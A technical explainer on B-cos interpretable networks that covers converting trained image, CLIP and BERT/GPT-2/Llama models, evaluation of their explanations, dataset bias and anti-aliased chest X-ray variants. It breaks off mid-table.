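For the extended paper, Böhle and colleagues again used 2 by 2 grids but slid the transformer across them in windows of its normal input size, so the photographs kept their normal scale. A 2 by 2 grid needs fewer window positions than a 3 by 3 grid, which saves computing time. It also raises the chance level, so the localisation scores of transformers and convolutional networks are not directly comparable.

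On the 250 shrunken grids of the earlier study, the contribution maps of the B-cos transformers scored on average 2.47 times as high as attention rollout, the best post-hoc method on the same models. Rollout averages 0.25 on such grids, so the maps' localisation score was about 0.62. The maps also scored 2.32 times as high as Integrated Gradients, the best method on ordinary transformers.

In one grid, the model's positive contributions added up to 13.6 for "black swan", 7.0 for "digital clock", 5.2 for "lion" and 3.3 for "forklift". This difference in evidence is visible only when the maps share a colour scale.

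The researchers also removed up to a quarter of the pixels from 250 images, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and measured the area between the two confidence curves. On B-cos transformers, the area for the contribution maps was 1.99 times the area for rollout. Comparisons with ordinary transformers are less certain in this test, because one model may tolerate missing pixels better than another.

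These figures come from transformers with attention priors, whose maps leave out no positional term. Omitting one would not lower a model's score in the grid pointing game, because the game compares positive pixel contributions only with each other. A transformer could therefore achieve a perfect localisation score even if its positional embeddings supplied most of the logit.

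## Converting trained image models into B-cos models

Arya and colleagues convert existing image models into B-cos networks instead of training new ones from scratch. In this procedure, called B-cosification, they modify parts of a trained network and then fine-tune it (train it further). An ordinary network is already a B-cos network with B = 1 and added biases, so most of the modifications leave its outputs unchanged.

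| Property | Ordinary network | B-cos network from scratch | Converted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour channels | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Normalised input | yes | no | yes |
| Length of weight vectors | free | 1 | free |
| Activation function | ReLU | none | ReLU |
| Biases | yes | no | no |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, adapted the procedure to language models, and Maser and colleagues converted further vision transformers in 2026.

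### Six channels with the same output

Ordinary image networks normalise each colour channel before the first layer. They subtract the channel's average μ and divide by its standard deviation σ, which turns a value s into s′ = (s − μ)/σ. The inverted channel, 1 − s, has the average 1 − μ and the same standard deviation, so it becomes −s′. The conversion gives each colour channel half of its old weight w and gives the inverted channel the negative of that half:

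(w/2) · s′ + (−w/2) · (−s′) = w · s′.

For example, suppose a red channel has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A red value of 0.8 normalizes to 1.2, and its inverse, 0.2, normalizes to −1.2. If the old weight was 3, the new weights are 1.5 and −1.5, and both versions of the layer compute 3.6.

This keeps the input in the form used in the network's original training, but it loses one advantage of the six-channel encoding. A pixel with exactly the average colour becomes a vector of zeros and cannot contribute. The contributions in a converted network therefore measure how a pixel differs from the average colour.

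### Activation functions

The conversion also keeps the ReLUs, which are compatible with the exact decomposition. The trained weights depend on them. When Arya and colleagues removed the ReLUs from a converted ResNet-18, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.5% to 63.4%, even though the B-cos layers still made the network non-linear.

Vision transformers usually use a smoother function called GELU, which multiplies each value by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the value. For example, an input of 1 becomes 0.84. This multiplier can serve as a dynamic weight.

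### Why the length of the weights can stop mattering

A B-cos unit normally divides its weight vector by its length. Trained networks have weight vectors of many different lengths, and forcing them all to length 1 would disrupt the network. Arya and colleagues leave the lengths alone, so the output becomes

‖w‖ ‖x‖ |cos(x, w)|^B, with the sign of the cosine.

*COMIX* (2025), which builds explanations from prototypes, also includes ‖w‖ in its formula for the transform. A unit's output can then be as large as ‖w‖ ‖x‖, and training could raise it by lengthening w instead of aligning it better with x.

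A batch normalisation layer after the unit removes this option because it divides the unit's outputs by their standard deviation, and multiplying the weights by 10 multiplies both by 10. In the following example, a unit processes two patches of length 1 that have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 with its weights.

| B | Length of w | Outputs | Outputs divided by their standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
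| 1 | 1 | 0.9, 0.3 | 3, 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 9, 3 | 3, 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.81, 0.09 | 2.25, 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1, 0.9 | 2.25, 0.25 |

Arya and colleagues point out that the same cancellation occurs in the B-cos networks of the extended 2023 design. Those networks have unit-norm weights, but the unit norm cannot affect the explanations where a normalisation layer follows the weights.

The original argument for alignment relies partly on unit-norm weights limiting a unit's output to ‖x‖. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the design to graphs, repeats this claim. A normalisation layer after the unit undermines this part of the argument because its learned factor γ has no upper limit, so the output can exceed ‖x‖.

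Neither a longer weight vector nor a larger γ changes the ratio between a unit's responses to two patches. In the example, the better-aligned patch produces 3 times the output of the other at B = 1 and 9 times at B = 2. This suggests that the exponent creates the alignment pressure and that the cap on the output is unnecessary. The ablations below are consistent with this, since converted networks without unit-norm weights localise classes about as well as B-cos networks trained from scratch.

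The cancellation requires a normalisation layer after every B-cos layer, and many networks do not have one. Arya and colleagues tested six vision transformers and found that unit-norm weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points in the smallest model and raised it by 0.8 to 2.0 points in the other five. They still left the weights unnormalised in their main experiments because this worked consistently well across all architectures.

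### Raising B and removing the biases

At this stage, the converted network computes the same function as before. Its weights can be drawn in colour, but the pictures are hard to read because the original training did not encourage the weights to align with the input. The last two changes, setting B to 2 and deleting the biases, alter the outputs, so the network needs fine-tuning to recover its accuracy. Arya and colleagues make both changes at once and train for 90 epochs on ImageNet. After one epoch, the explanations in their examples resemble those of a B-cos network.

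They also tried gentler transitions on a ResNet-18:

- Raising B gradually over all 90 epochs gave a localisation score of 88.8% in the grid pointing game, compared with 87.6% for the abrupt change, but lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.
- Letting training choose B gave 89.4% localisation and 71.8% accuracy.
- Shrinking the biases gradually, with a strong penalty on their size, gave 91.2% localisation and 71.6% accuracy.

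Removing the biases all at once is simpler than penalizing them and works nearly as well. It also guarantees completeness, whereas a penalty only pushes the biases close to zero and can leave a small remainder.

### The separate effects of B and of the biases

Arya and colleagues varied B and the biases in two separate sets of experiments on ResNet-18. They do not say what they held fixed in each, but both sets include the same result for B = 2 without biases. This implies that they varied B in networks without biases, and varied the biases in networks with B = 2. The table below arranges the localisation scores on that assumption. Chance is 11%.

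| | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | 21.4% (original network) | 33.9% |
| B = 2 | 47.2% | 87.6% |

Neither change is enough on its own in this network. Removing the biases adds 12.5 points at B = 1 and 40.4 points at B = 2. The comparison is imperfect because the original network was not fine-tuned and uses ordinary batch normalisation. B need not reach 2, since B = 1.5 already gave 84.3%.

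The appendix repeats the experiments on three other networks, with one training run each, and there the biases matter much less.

| Network | Original | B = 1, no biases | B = 2, with biases | B = 2, no biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (v1) | 24.8% | 45.8% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| ResNet-50 (v2) | 24.2% | 46.1% | 88.5% | 91.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.2% | 30.4% | 86.9% | 91.2% |

The two ResNet-50 models have the same architecture but different starting weights. The v2 weights come from longer training with stronger augmentation.

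Raising B is therefore necessary for localisation in all four networks, while removing the explicit biases is necessary only in ResNet-18. The other three networks still need their biases removed for the explanation to be complete. The grid pointing game does not test this, because it does not measure any part of the output that is missing from the explanation map.

### Smaller choices that change the explanations

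Arya and colleagues also changed single components of the converted ResNet-18, again with one training run each.

| Change | Accuracy | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 86.8% |
| Batch normalisation subtracts the stored mean | 71.0% | 28.8% |
| Network averages over positions before classifying | 71.5% | 63.8% |
| Fixed constant on the logits removed | 70.8% | 92.6% |
| Max pooling after the first layer | 71.4% | 87.7% |

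The stored mean in batch normalisation lowered the score more than the explicit biases, which reduced it only to 47.2%. Deleting every parameter labelled "bias" but keeping ordinary batch normalisation would lose almost all the benefit of the conversion, and the mistake would be easy to miss because accuracy would hardly change.

An ordinary ResNet averages its final features over all positions in the image and then classifies the average. The converted network classifies each position and then averages the results. The order makes no difference with a linear classifier, but it matters with a B-cos classifier because each position gets its own scaling factor only if the network classifies first.

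For example, suppose that B = 2, the weights for a class are (1, 0), and two positions have the features (4, 0) and (3, 4). Classifying first gives outputs of 4 and 1.8, so the first position, which is better aligned with the weights, supplies 69% of the logit. Averaging first gives (3.5, 2), and its single scaling factor applies equally to both positions, so the first position supplies only 57%.

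### Accuracy and training time

Arya and colleagues converted twelve ImageNet classifiers, of which four were convolutional networks and eight were vision transformers. Half of the transformers had a convolutional stem. The speed-up in the table compares the 90 epochs used to train a B-cos network from scratch with the number of fine-tuning epochs the converted network needed to match its accuracy. The column "Original, trained further" shows the ordinary network after another 90 epochs with the same fine-tuning recipe.

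| Network | Original | Converted | Original, trained further | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50 (v1) | 76.1% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50 (v2) | 80.9% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 9.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 76.3% | 76.1% | 5.0 |
| Transformer, Tiny | 70.3% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 9.0 |
| Transformer, Small | 74.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% | 9.0 |
| Transformer, Base | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.8% | 1.6 |
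| Transformer, Large | 75.8% | 75.5% | 75.7% | 1.4 |
| Tiny with stem | 72.6% | 72.3% | 74.8% | 9.0 |
| Small with stem | 75.7% | 76.0% | 76.9% | 2.8 |
| Base with stem | 76.8% | 76.7% | 77.2% | never matched |
| Large with stem | 77.9% | 77.1% | 77.6% | never matched |

On average, the converted networks were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch for 90 epochs, and reached the same accuracy 5.2 times faster. About two thirds of the accuracy gain came from three small transformers, which do badly when trained from scratch as B-cos models. The average speed-up covers only the ten converted networks that matched the accuracy of their from-scratch counterparts, and it leaves out the original training. When the researchers trained the from-scratch networks for another 90 epochs too, the converted networks' average lead fell to about 1.4 points.

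The conversion also raised the localisation scores to about the level of B-cos networks trained from scratch. Compared with the original networks' own contribution maps, scores rose by 66 to 71 points for the convolutional networks and by 33 to 47 points for the transformers, which were tested on 2 by 2 grids with a higher chance level. For ResNet-50 (v1) and DenseNet-121, the converted networks' maps also scored higher than every post-hoc method the researchers applied to the originals, including GradCAM and Integrated Gradients.

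### Whether the conversion costs accuracy

With equal training, the ordinary networks were more accurate than the converted ones in ten of the twelve cases, and by about three quarters of a percentage point on average over all twelve. The gap was largest for the Tiny transformers, at 2.5 points or more. Five of the converted networks were more accurate than the original versions, but the converted networks had trained for longer. Extra training alone raised ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 71.0%, which accounts for most of the converted version's apparent gain.

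ResNet-50 (v2) fell 3.6 points, from 80.9% to 77.3%. Most of the loss comes from the fine-tuning recipe, because the ordinary network also fell, to 77.7%, under the same recipe. That recipe uses only random crops and horizontal flips, while the v2 weights came from a more elaborate procedure. A B-cos ResNet-50 trained from scratch on a longer schedule reached 79.5%, so conversion with this recipe does not produce the best known B-cos model of that architecture.

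Using unit-norm weights could reduce the loss of accuracy. With them, the converted Base transformer reached 76.9%, and the Small and Base transformers with a stem reached 78.0% and 78.3%. All three exceeded the ordinary networks with equal training by about a percentage point. The other three transformers in that test were still less accurate than the ordinary networks, and the researchers did not report localisation scores for any of the six.

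The starting weights also matter. A ResNet-50 with the converted architecture but random initial weights reached only 72.7% under the same recipe. Starting from the weights of DINO, a model trained on unlabeled images, gave 77.0%.

### Converting CLIP

Conversion makes the most sense for models that are too expensive to retrain, such as OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors called embeddings. It was trained to place the embeddings of matching images and captions close together. This lets it classify images without training on the specific classes, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a short caption for each class, and CLIP predicts the class whose caption embedding is closest to the image embedding.

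Arya and colleagues converted the ResNet-50 image encoder of a CLIP model and left the text encoder unchanged. They passed the same images through the original and converted image encoders and used the original's embeddings as the training signal. The loss, known as SigLIP, classified each pair of an original and a new embedding by whether both came from the same image, so this training required no class labels or captions. The researchers trained one version on ImageNet and another on the images of CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web.

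The baseline was Text2Concept, which leaves a B-cos ResNet-50 unchanged and trains a single linear layer to translate its features into CLIP embeddings. On natural images, the average zero-shot accuracy was 51.5% for the original CLIP, 47.2% for the converted version trained on ImageNet, 44.7% for the converted version trained on CC3M and 34.6% for Text2Concept. Results on individual datasets vary widely.

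| Dataset | Original CLIP | Converted on ImageNet | Converted on CC3M | Text2Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60% | 59% | 52% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71% | 71% | 71% | 35% |
| Flower species | 66% | 58% | 56% | 7% |
| Car models | 54% | 37% | 35% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 35% | 21% | 32% | 5% |
| House numbers | 30% | 11% | 13% | 8% |

The conversion preserved CLIP's ability to recognise common objects, but much of its ability to tell car models apart or read digits was lost, perhaps because the fine-tuning data contained few such images. The converted model nearly matches the original on ImageNet partly because this version was trained on ImageNet images.

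The embeddings may still contain much of the lost information. When the researchers trained a linear classifier on them, the version converted on ImageNet averaged 76.7% on natural images, compared with 77.8% for the original. That comparison covers fewer datasets, but it suggests that the new embeddings still distinguish most images and are less aligned with the text encoder.

### Why maps of the whole-image embedding are diffuse

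A converted CLIP can explain its response to any phrase. The text embedding t is a fixed vector, and the image embedding is e = W(x)x, so their cosine similarity is

tᵀW(x)x / (‖t‖ ‖e‖).

This product gives each pixel's contribution. Arya and colleagues entered "dog", "human" and "flowers" for one photograph and got a different map for each word. The maps show much finer detail than those GradCAM produces for the original CLIP.

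But CLIP computes one embedding for the whole image. Its last layer takes a weighted average of the value vectors from all positions, using attention weights that do not depend on the phrase. The embedding therefore mixes the dog with the grass and the sky, and positions that match the phrase only weakly still contribute to the similarity. Together, these many weak contributions make the map diffuse.

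To get a sharper map, the researchers combine the value vectors, weighting each by its cosine similarity to the phrase raised to a power p.

| p | Weight of the best-matching position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 7 | 89% |
| 19 | 99.9% |
| infinite | 100% |

In their examples, higher powers produce maps that concentrate on the named object. These maps show where the model finds the best match for a phrase. They no longer explain the similarity that CLIP uses to classify the image, because a high power discards positions that contributed to it, which can include the background.

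## B-cos language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token, and a transformer then combines information across these vectors. BERT, a widely used model of this kind, was trained on a large body of text to fill in missing words. Developers turn it into a classifier by adding a small prediction head and fine-tuning the whole network on labelled examples.

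Wang and colleagues convert BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, into B-cos networks while fine-tuning them. They use three datasets: AG News (news items on four topics), IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) and HateXplain (online posts that are toxic or not toxic).

### Conversion and task training in one step

The conversion removes every bias, including those in attention and layer normalisation, and replaces the linear layers with B-cos layers that start from BERT's trained weights. B is 1.5 for AG News and HateXplain and 1.25 for IMDB, compared with 2 for the converted image models. The loss is binary cross-entropy, as in the image models.

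Another obstacle is the tanh function in BERT's prediction head, which maps any value to the range from −1 to 1. One can treat such a function as a dynamic weight by dividing its output by its input, but the division can go wrong near zero. The sigmoid, which other heads use, outputs about 0.5 there, so its weight is about 50 for an input of 0.01 and about −50 for an input of −0.01. The weight of tanh stays close to 1, but computing it means dividing one tiny number by another. Wang and colleagues observed unstable explanations when they kept these functions, so they removed them and relied on the B-cos layers for non-linearity.

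Arya and colleagues had converted image models that could already do their task. BERT cannot classify film reviews before fine-tuning, so researchers must choose how to order conversion and fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues compared several orders on IMDB.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Training steps to best validation result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.06% | 6,670 |
| Conversion and task training together | 91.00% | 4,330 |
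| The same, from random weights | 88.25% | 4,330 |
| Task for 3 epochs, then conversion for 2 | 91.38% | 7,000 |
| Conversion on general text for 20 epochs, then task for 5 | 92.87% | 37,000 |

The combined procedure takes the fewest training steps. Training for twenty epochs on 25,000 Wikipedia sentences before training on the task recovers about three fifths of the lost accuracy, but takes more than eight times as many steps.

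On IMDB, the B-cos BERT is 3.06 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. On AG News and HateXplain, Wang and colleagues report a loss of about 1 point, averaged over three training runs. Their more detailed HateXplain results suggest a larger loss, from 80.77% for the ordinary BERT to 78.64% for the B-cos version.

### What a token's contribution includes

A token's contribution to a class is the dot product of its embedding and the dynamic weights for that class. The weights for an image pixel can be drawn as a colour, but the entries of an embedding don't correspond to colours, so the explanation is one number per token, usually shown as green or red shading.

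BERT forms each embedding by adding three vectors, which represent the word, its position in the text and the segment it belongs to. Wang and colleagues treat this sum as the input, so each token's contribution includes the positional part and nothing remains unattributed. In a B-cos vision transformer, by contrast, the positional embeddings leave a remainder outside the pixel map.

Suppose a token has the word vector (2, 1), the position vector (0.5, −1) and the dynamic weights (1, 2), and ignore the segment.

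| | Vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Word | (2, 1) | 4 |
| Position | (0.5, −1) | −1.5 |
| Token as shown | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 |

Wang and colleagues report only the sum, 2.5, and a reader will probably credit all of it to the word. Software could report the 4 and the −1.5 separately and still be exact, because the same weights multiply both parts.

The explanation can also attribute some of the score to tokens that aren't words. BERT adds markers at the start and end of every text. The start marker has the same embedding and position each time, so a network without biases can use it as a constant input, much as the CIFAR-10 networks used image edges. The explanation then includes the marker's contribution, which provides no information about the text.

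### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the sequence pointing game

Two of the tests remove tokens and measure the effect on p, the probability of the predicted class.

- Comprehensiveness is the drop in p after masking the k% of tokens with the highest contributions. Higher is better, because removing the real evidence should hurt.
- Sufficiency is the drop in p after keeping only those k%. Lower is better, and a negative value means that the model became more confident.

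Both scores summarise the results for k = 10, 20, ..., 90. Suppose a model gives a post a 0.90 probability of being toxic. If masking the top 20% of tokens lowers this to 0.30, comprehensiveness at k = 20 is 60 points. If the model gives 0.95 when it sees only those tokens, sufficiency is −5 points.

Wang and colleagues add the sequence pointing game, a text version of the grid pointing game. They join two texts of different classes, such as a sports report and a science report, into one input. For each class, they compute the share of positive contribution that falls on that class's text, then average the two shares. If 80% of the positive contribution to "sports" falls on the sports report and 70% of the positive contribution to "science" falls on the science report, the score is 75.

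Attention weights always score exactly 50, the chance level, because, like attention rollout, they do not depend on the class. The researchers cut both texts to the same length and shuffle their order. They use only texts that the ordinary model still classifies correctly after the cut, with at least 75% confidence, and reuse the same pairs for the other models. If anything, this favours the ordinary model.

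### Scores against post-hoc methods

The post-hoc methods include LIME, Sequential Integrated Gradients (a version of Integrated Gradients for text), Shapley value sampling (which estimates SHAP-style shares from random samples), and DecompX (which tracks each token's share of the activations from layer to layer). Wang and colleagues applied them to an ordinary BERT and to one trained with Saloss, an extra loss term meant to make explanations more faithful. The table gives the best post-hoc score in each case.

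| Dataset and measure | Best on ordinary BERT | Best on Saloss BERT | B-cos BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, comprehensiveness | 52.16 | 59.37 | 64.22 |
| AG News, sufficiency | 0.06 | 0.30 | −1.26 |
| AG News, pointing game | 84.48 | 76.16 | 87.92 |
| IMDB, comprehensiveness | 58.29 | 65.38 | 74.18 |
| IMDB, sufficiency | 2.41 | 3.17 | −2.87 |
| IMDB, pointing game | 71.29 | 70.23 | 70.43 |
| HateXplain, comprehensiveness | 44.86 | 58.71 | 59.66 |
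| HateXplain, sufficiency | 2.43 | 13.23 | −4.89 |
| HateXplain, pointing game | 67.17 | 72.36 | 77.57 |

With BERT, the B-cos explanations score best in eight of the nine comparisons, some of them narrowly. The exception is the IMDB pointing game, where Shapley value sampling on the ordinary BERT is slightly ahead. With DistilBERT, the B-cos explanations score best in all nine, but neither Saloss nor DecompX was included. The RoBERTa results are more mixed: DecompX has the better pointing game score on AG News (90.38 to 86.63), and Saloss models do better on the IMDB pointing game and on comprehensiveness for HateXplain.

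As in the pixel removal test, comparisons between different networks are less certain, because one network may react more strongly to masked words than another. Of the post-hoc methods, the researchers ran only input times gradient on the B-cos BERT. On HateXplain, it scored 44.93 for comprehensiveness and 53.57 on the pointing game, while the contributions from the dynamic weights scored 59.66 and 77.57. This confirms that gradients are the wrong weights for a transformer, but it doesn't show how well DecompX or Shapley value sampling would explain the same B-cos network.

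Wang and colleagues also undid parts of the design one at a time on HateXplain.

| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full B-cos BERT | 59.66 | −4.89 | 77.57 |
| B = 1 | 57.19 | −2.57 | 70.18 |
| Softmax loss | 49.22 | −7.91 | 79.21 |
| Biases and head activation kept | 52.23 | −3.80 | 74.30 |
| Dynamic weights of an ordinary BERT | 44.92 | 2.80 | 70.20 |

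The most surprising result is in the last row, where the ordinary BERT's own contribution map has a higher pointing score than every post-hoc method applied to that model, even without any conversion and with the bias remainder left out. Alignment pressure raises the score by about 7 points, whereas raising B from 1 to 2 in the converted ResNet-18 more than doubled the localisation score. The two tests have different chance levels, but the smaller gain in BERT suggests that an ordinary language model's dynamic weights are much less noisy to begin with, at least when summed over a whole embedding.

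Training with binary cross-entropy raises comprehensiveness by 10 points, but the softmax loss gives slightly better results on the other two measures.

### Ratings by five annotators

Tests of B-cos image models had relied on automatic measures. Wang and colleagues ran the first human study of B-cos explanations, with 50 texts from AG News and 50 from HateXplain for which the ordinary and the B-cos BERT made the same prediction. Five annotators saw each text with four explanations in random order, one from the B-cos model and three from post-hoc methods on the ordinary model. They gave each explanation two ratings from 1 to 5:

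- Interpretability is how easily a person can understand the model's reasoning from the explanation. A 5 requires that it highlight only the most relevant words.
- Agreement is how closely the explanation matches the reasoning a human would use for the same prediction.

The B-cos explanations had the highest average on both scales, and the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The texts were short (under 40 tokens for AG News and under 25 for HateXplain), so the result may not carry over to a long film review.

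The ratings show that people find the B-cos explanations clear and sensible, but not that the explanations are faithful, because the annotators couldn't check what the network computed. The interpretability scale also favors explanations that highlight few words, as B-cos explanations tend to do. Yet if a model classifies a post as toxic because of a harmless word, a faithful explanation highlights that word and so deserves a low rating. Asking people to predict from the explanations how the model would respond to an edited text would test their understanding more directly.

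### The cost of an explanation

An explanation again takes one forward and one backward pass. Wang and colleagues measured the computing resources needed to explain each IMDB text on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

| Method | Seconds | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 0.08 | 2.82 |
| DecompX | 0.76 | 48.38 |
| LIME | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Shapley value sampling | 37.22 | 21.95 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | 67.46 | 29.09 |

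The table omits input times gradient, which also needs just one backward pass and should cost about the same as the B-cos explanation.

### Why a larger B stops helping

On CIFAR-10, localisation kept improving as B rose to 2.5, while accuracy fell slightly. Language models degrade at much lower values of B. The table gives averages over three training runs of BERT on HateXplain. Entropy measures how evenly an explanation spreads over the tokens.

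| B | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Pointing game | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.57% | 55.09 | −4.25 | 69.75 | 3.09 |
| 1.25 | 79.23% | 58.99 | −5.71 | 77.26 | 2.79 |
| 1.5 | 78.10% | 59.64 | −5.47 | 77.79 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 77.48% | 54.44 | −6.69 | 76.79 | 2.28 |
| 2.5 | 73.55% | 27.11 | −5.47 | 77.25 | 1.89 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse in comprehensiveness to sparsity. At a high B, only a few tokens have contributions clearly different from zero, so the others are ranked almost arbitrarily, and comprehensiveness depends on that ranking at every k. They trace the sparsity to layers where some weights match a few patterns very well and most inputs badly. These layers produce strongly negative outputs, which the next GELU multiplies by almost zero.

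The contrast with images is partly due to the choice of measure. The pointing game is the measure most like the image test, and its score hardly changes between B = 1.25 and B = 2.5.

Sparsity alone also doesn't fully explain the last row. If the decision depended on a few words, masking them should sharply lower the probability, and comprehensiveness would be high. Reliance on the start marker would explain both measures. At B = 2.5, the model gives more weight to the start and end markers, and the test never masks the start marker. A prediction based largely on this marker would change little when the highest-ranked words are masked, which gives low comprehensiveness, or when everything else is masked, which gives good sufficiency.

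### Amplified dataset bias

About 60% of the posts in HateXplain are labelled "toxic". At B = 2.5, the model predicted "toxic" considerably more often than the ordinary BERT, and its accuracy averaged over the two classes fell. The start and end markers appear in every input, and their contributions are consistent with the model having stored this tendency in them. Wang and colleagues saw no such shift on AG News and IMDB, whose classes are balanced.

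They also looked at test posts that contain the word "black".

| | Share of these posts called toxic |
|---|---|
| Labels in the dataset | 49.02% |
| Ordinary BERT | 52.94% |
| B-cos, B = 1 | 59.80% |
| B-cos, B = 1.5 | 56.86% |
| B-cos, B = 2.5 | 73.53% |

All five percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 102. If there were 102 posts, the rise from the ordinary model to B = 1.5 is four predictions, too few to establish an effect, and the rise to B = 2.5 is 21. The increase is not steady, since B = 1 is worse than B = 1.5. Some of the jump at 2.5 may also reflect a general tendency of the model to predict "toxic", rather than the effect of this particular word.

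In one example, all three B-cos models wrongly classified a post complaining about racist stereotypes as toxic. When the researchers replaced "blacks" with "whites", confidence in that prediction fell from 69.93% to 53.91% at B = 1, from 92.54% to 8.93% at B = 1.5, and from 99.70% to 6.84% at B = 2.5. For this post, the alignment pressure made the prediction depend much more on a single word, even at the B that the researchers recommend for the dataset. The explanations revealed the problem by assigning most of the contribution to that word, so a developer could try to correct the model.

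Other explanations are harder to use. In one harmless post, the placeholder for a user name received a high contribution, probably because of a recurring pattern in the data. In another, a racial slur counted as evidence for "not toxic". Phrases are a more general problem. The contributions of "not" and "good" usually add up to a sensible total for "not good", but "good" alone is positive in some texts and negative in others. Completeness fixes only the total, and the network's internal computation determines how it is split between the two words. Wang and colleagues therefore consider these explanations best suited to tasks where single words or phrases decide the answer, and less informative for fact checking or multi-step reasoning.

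### Models that generate text

The same work extends the design to models that generate text one token at a time. The researchers converted GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, which has roughly a billion parameters and is the largest B-cos language model so far. They set B to only 1.1, then trained GPT-2 further on 500,000 sentences of web text and Llama on 4 million. The final layer stays linear because it shares its weights with the embeddings. Since those weights have no fixed length, the model could lower a binary cross-entropy loss simply by making them longer, so the researchers kept the standard softmax loss.

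Llama also handles position differently from BERT. It rotates the query and key vectors inside attention rather than adding position vectors to the embeddings, so position affects only the dynamic weights and the contributions come only from the words.

On held-out web text, the prediction error fell from 3.10 to 3.04 for GPT-2 and rose from 2.51 to 2.64 for Llama. The paper labels these values as perplexities, but they are so low that they are probably logarithms. If so, Llama's perplexity rose from about 12.3 to 14.0, which is noticeably worse even though the model had just trained on the same kind of text.

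To test the explanations, the researchers examined why a model preferred the right next word to a wrong one, for example "herself" to "himself" after "Katherine can't help". They ranked the earlier tokens by contribution and recorded 1 divided by the rank of the token that determines the right word, here "Katherine". A perfect average is 1, which means that this token always ranked first.

| | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, names | Llama, grammar | Llama, names |
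|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.513 | 0.236 | 0.513 | 0.233 |
| Removing one token at a time | 0.637 | 0.852 | 0.620 | 0.477 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.739 | 1.0 | not tested | not tested |
| B-cos | 0.756 | 1.0 | 0.697 | 0.991 |

In the "names" task, the model predicts which of two people received an object. ALTI-Logit, a post-hoc method that follows contributions through the layers, nearly matches the B-cos explanations on GPT-2. The Llama columns don't include ALTI-Logit, so the B-cos lead there might be smaller than it looks.

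Models without biases, which include many recent language models, can be decomposed exactly without conversion. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, wrote unmodified models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other families as one matrix per input token. As in B-cos transformers, the software holds the input-dependent factors constant during the backward pass. Adding up the tokens' contributions reproduced the predicted output vector with a relative error of about one in a million, or one in a thousand at lower numerical precision. The largest model, a compressed version of Llama 3.3, has 70 billion parameters.

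Golden also looked for readable structure in these matrices. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", some of the strongest input directions matched tokens such as "bridge" and "Marin", but others had no clear connection to the prompt. These models were trained without alignment pressure, so any structure they have came from ordinary training. Nobody has yet compared their contribution maps with those of a B-cos model of similar size. Such a comparison would show whether conversion is worthwhile for large language models.

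Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, has a different kind of exact decomposition. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) place a layer of concepts between the transformer and the output, so that each logit is a sum of concept contributions. An ordinary transformer computes the concepts, and the decomposition does not extend to the input tokens.

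## B-cos networks for chest X-rays, graphs and image generation

Researchers have also built B-cos networks for chest X-rays, for graphs such as molecules, and for generating images from text. The X-ray networks are B-cos classifiers with different downsampling layers. The graph networks add up information from neighbouring nodes, and the image generators apply one B-cos network many times in a row.

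### Why contribution maps of X-rays show a grid

In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks*, Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper (2025) trained B-cos networks to detect lung and heart conditions. The contribution maps showed a regular grid over the anatomy, which could mislead a radiologist.

The grid comes from the layers that shrink the image. Most convolutional networks halve the resolution several times by moving a filter two pixels at a time instead of one, which is known as a stride of 2. For example, a filter with the weights (1, 1, 1) might move along a row of pixels, centred on pixels 2, 4, 6 and so on. It covers pixel 4 once but pixel 3 twice, when it is centred on pixel 2 and on pixel 4. If the next layer adds up the results, odd pixels have a weight of 2 and even pixels a weight of 1, so on an evenly grey image the contributions alternate between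 high and low. In two dimensions the weights are 4, 2 and 1, which makes a grid, and each further layer with a stride of 2 can add a coarser one.

The map is still exact, because the network gives some pixels more routes to the output than others. This pattern comes from the architecture, unlike the CIFAR-10 networks' use of image edges to raise every score.

Kleinmann and colleagues describe the underlying problem as aliasing, the distortion that results from sampling a signal too coarsely. If a row of values alternates between 1 and 0, keeping every second value gives either all ones or all zeros, depending on where the sampling starts. The standard remedy is to smooth the values first. The researchers therefore split each such layer into a convolution with a stride of 1, a MaxOut step, and a pooling layer that smooths the result before shrinking it. They tried three kinds of pooling:

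- BlurPool averages each value with its neighbours, using fixed weights such as ¼, ½ and ¼.
- FLCPooling converts the values into frequencies, deletes those that are too high for the smaller grid, and converts the rest back.
- ASAP refines FLCPooling by fading out the high frequencies gradually, because a sharp cut-off can cause ripples.

In the example, BlurPool gives every pixel the same weight.

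| Method | Weight of odd pixels | Weight of even pixels |
|---|---|---|
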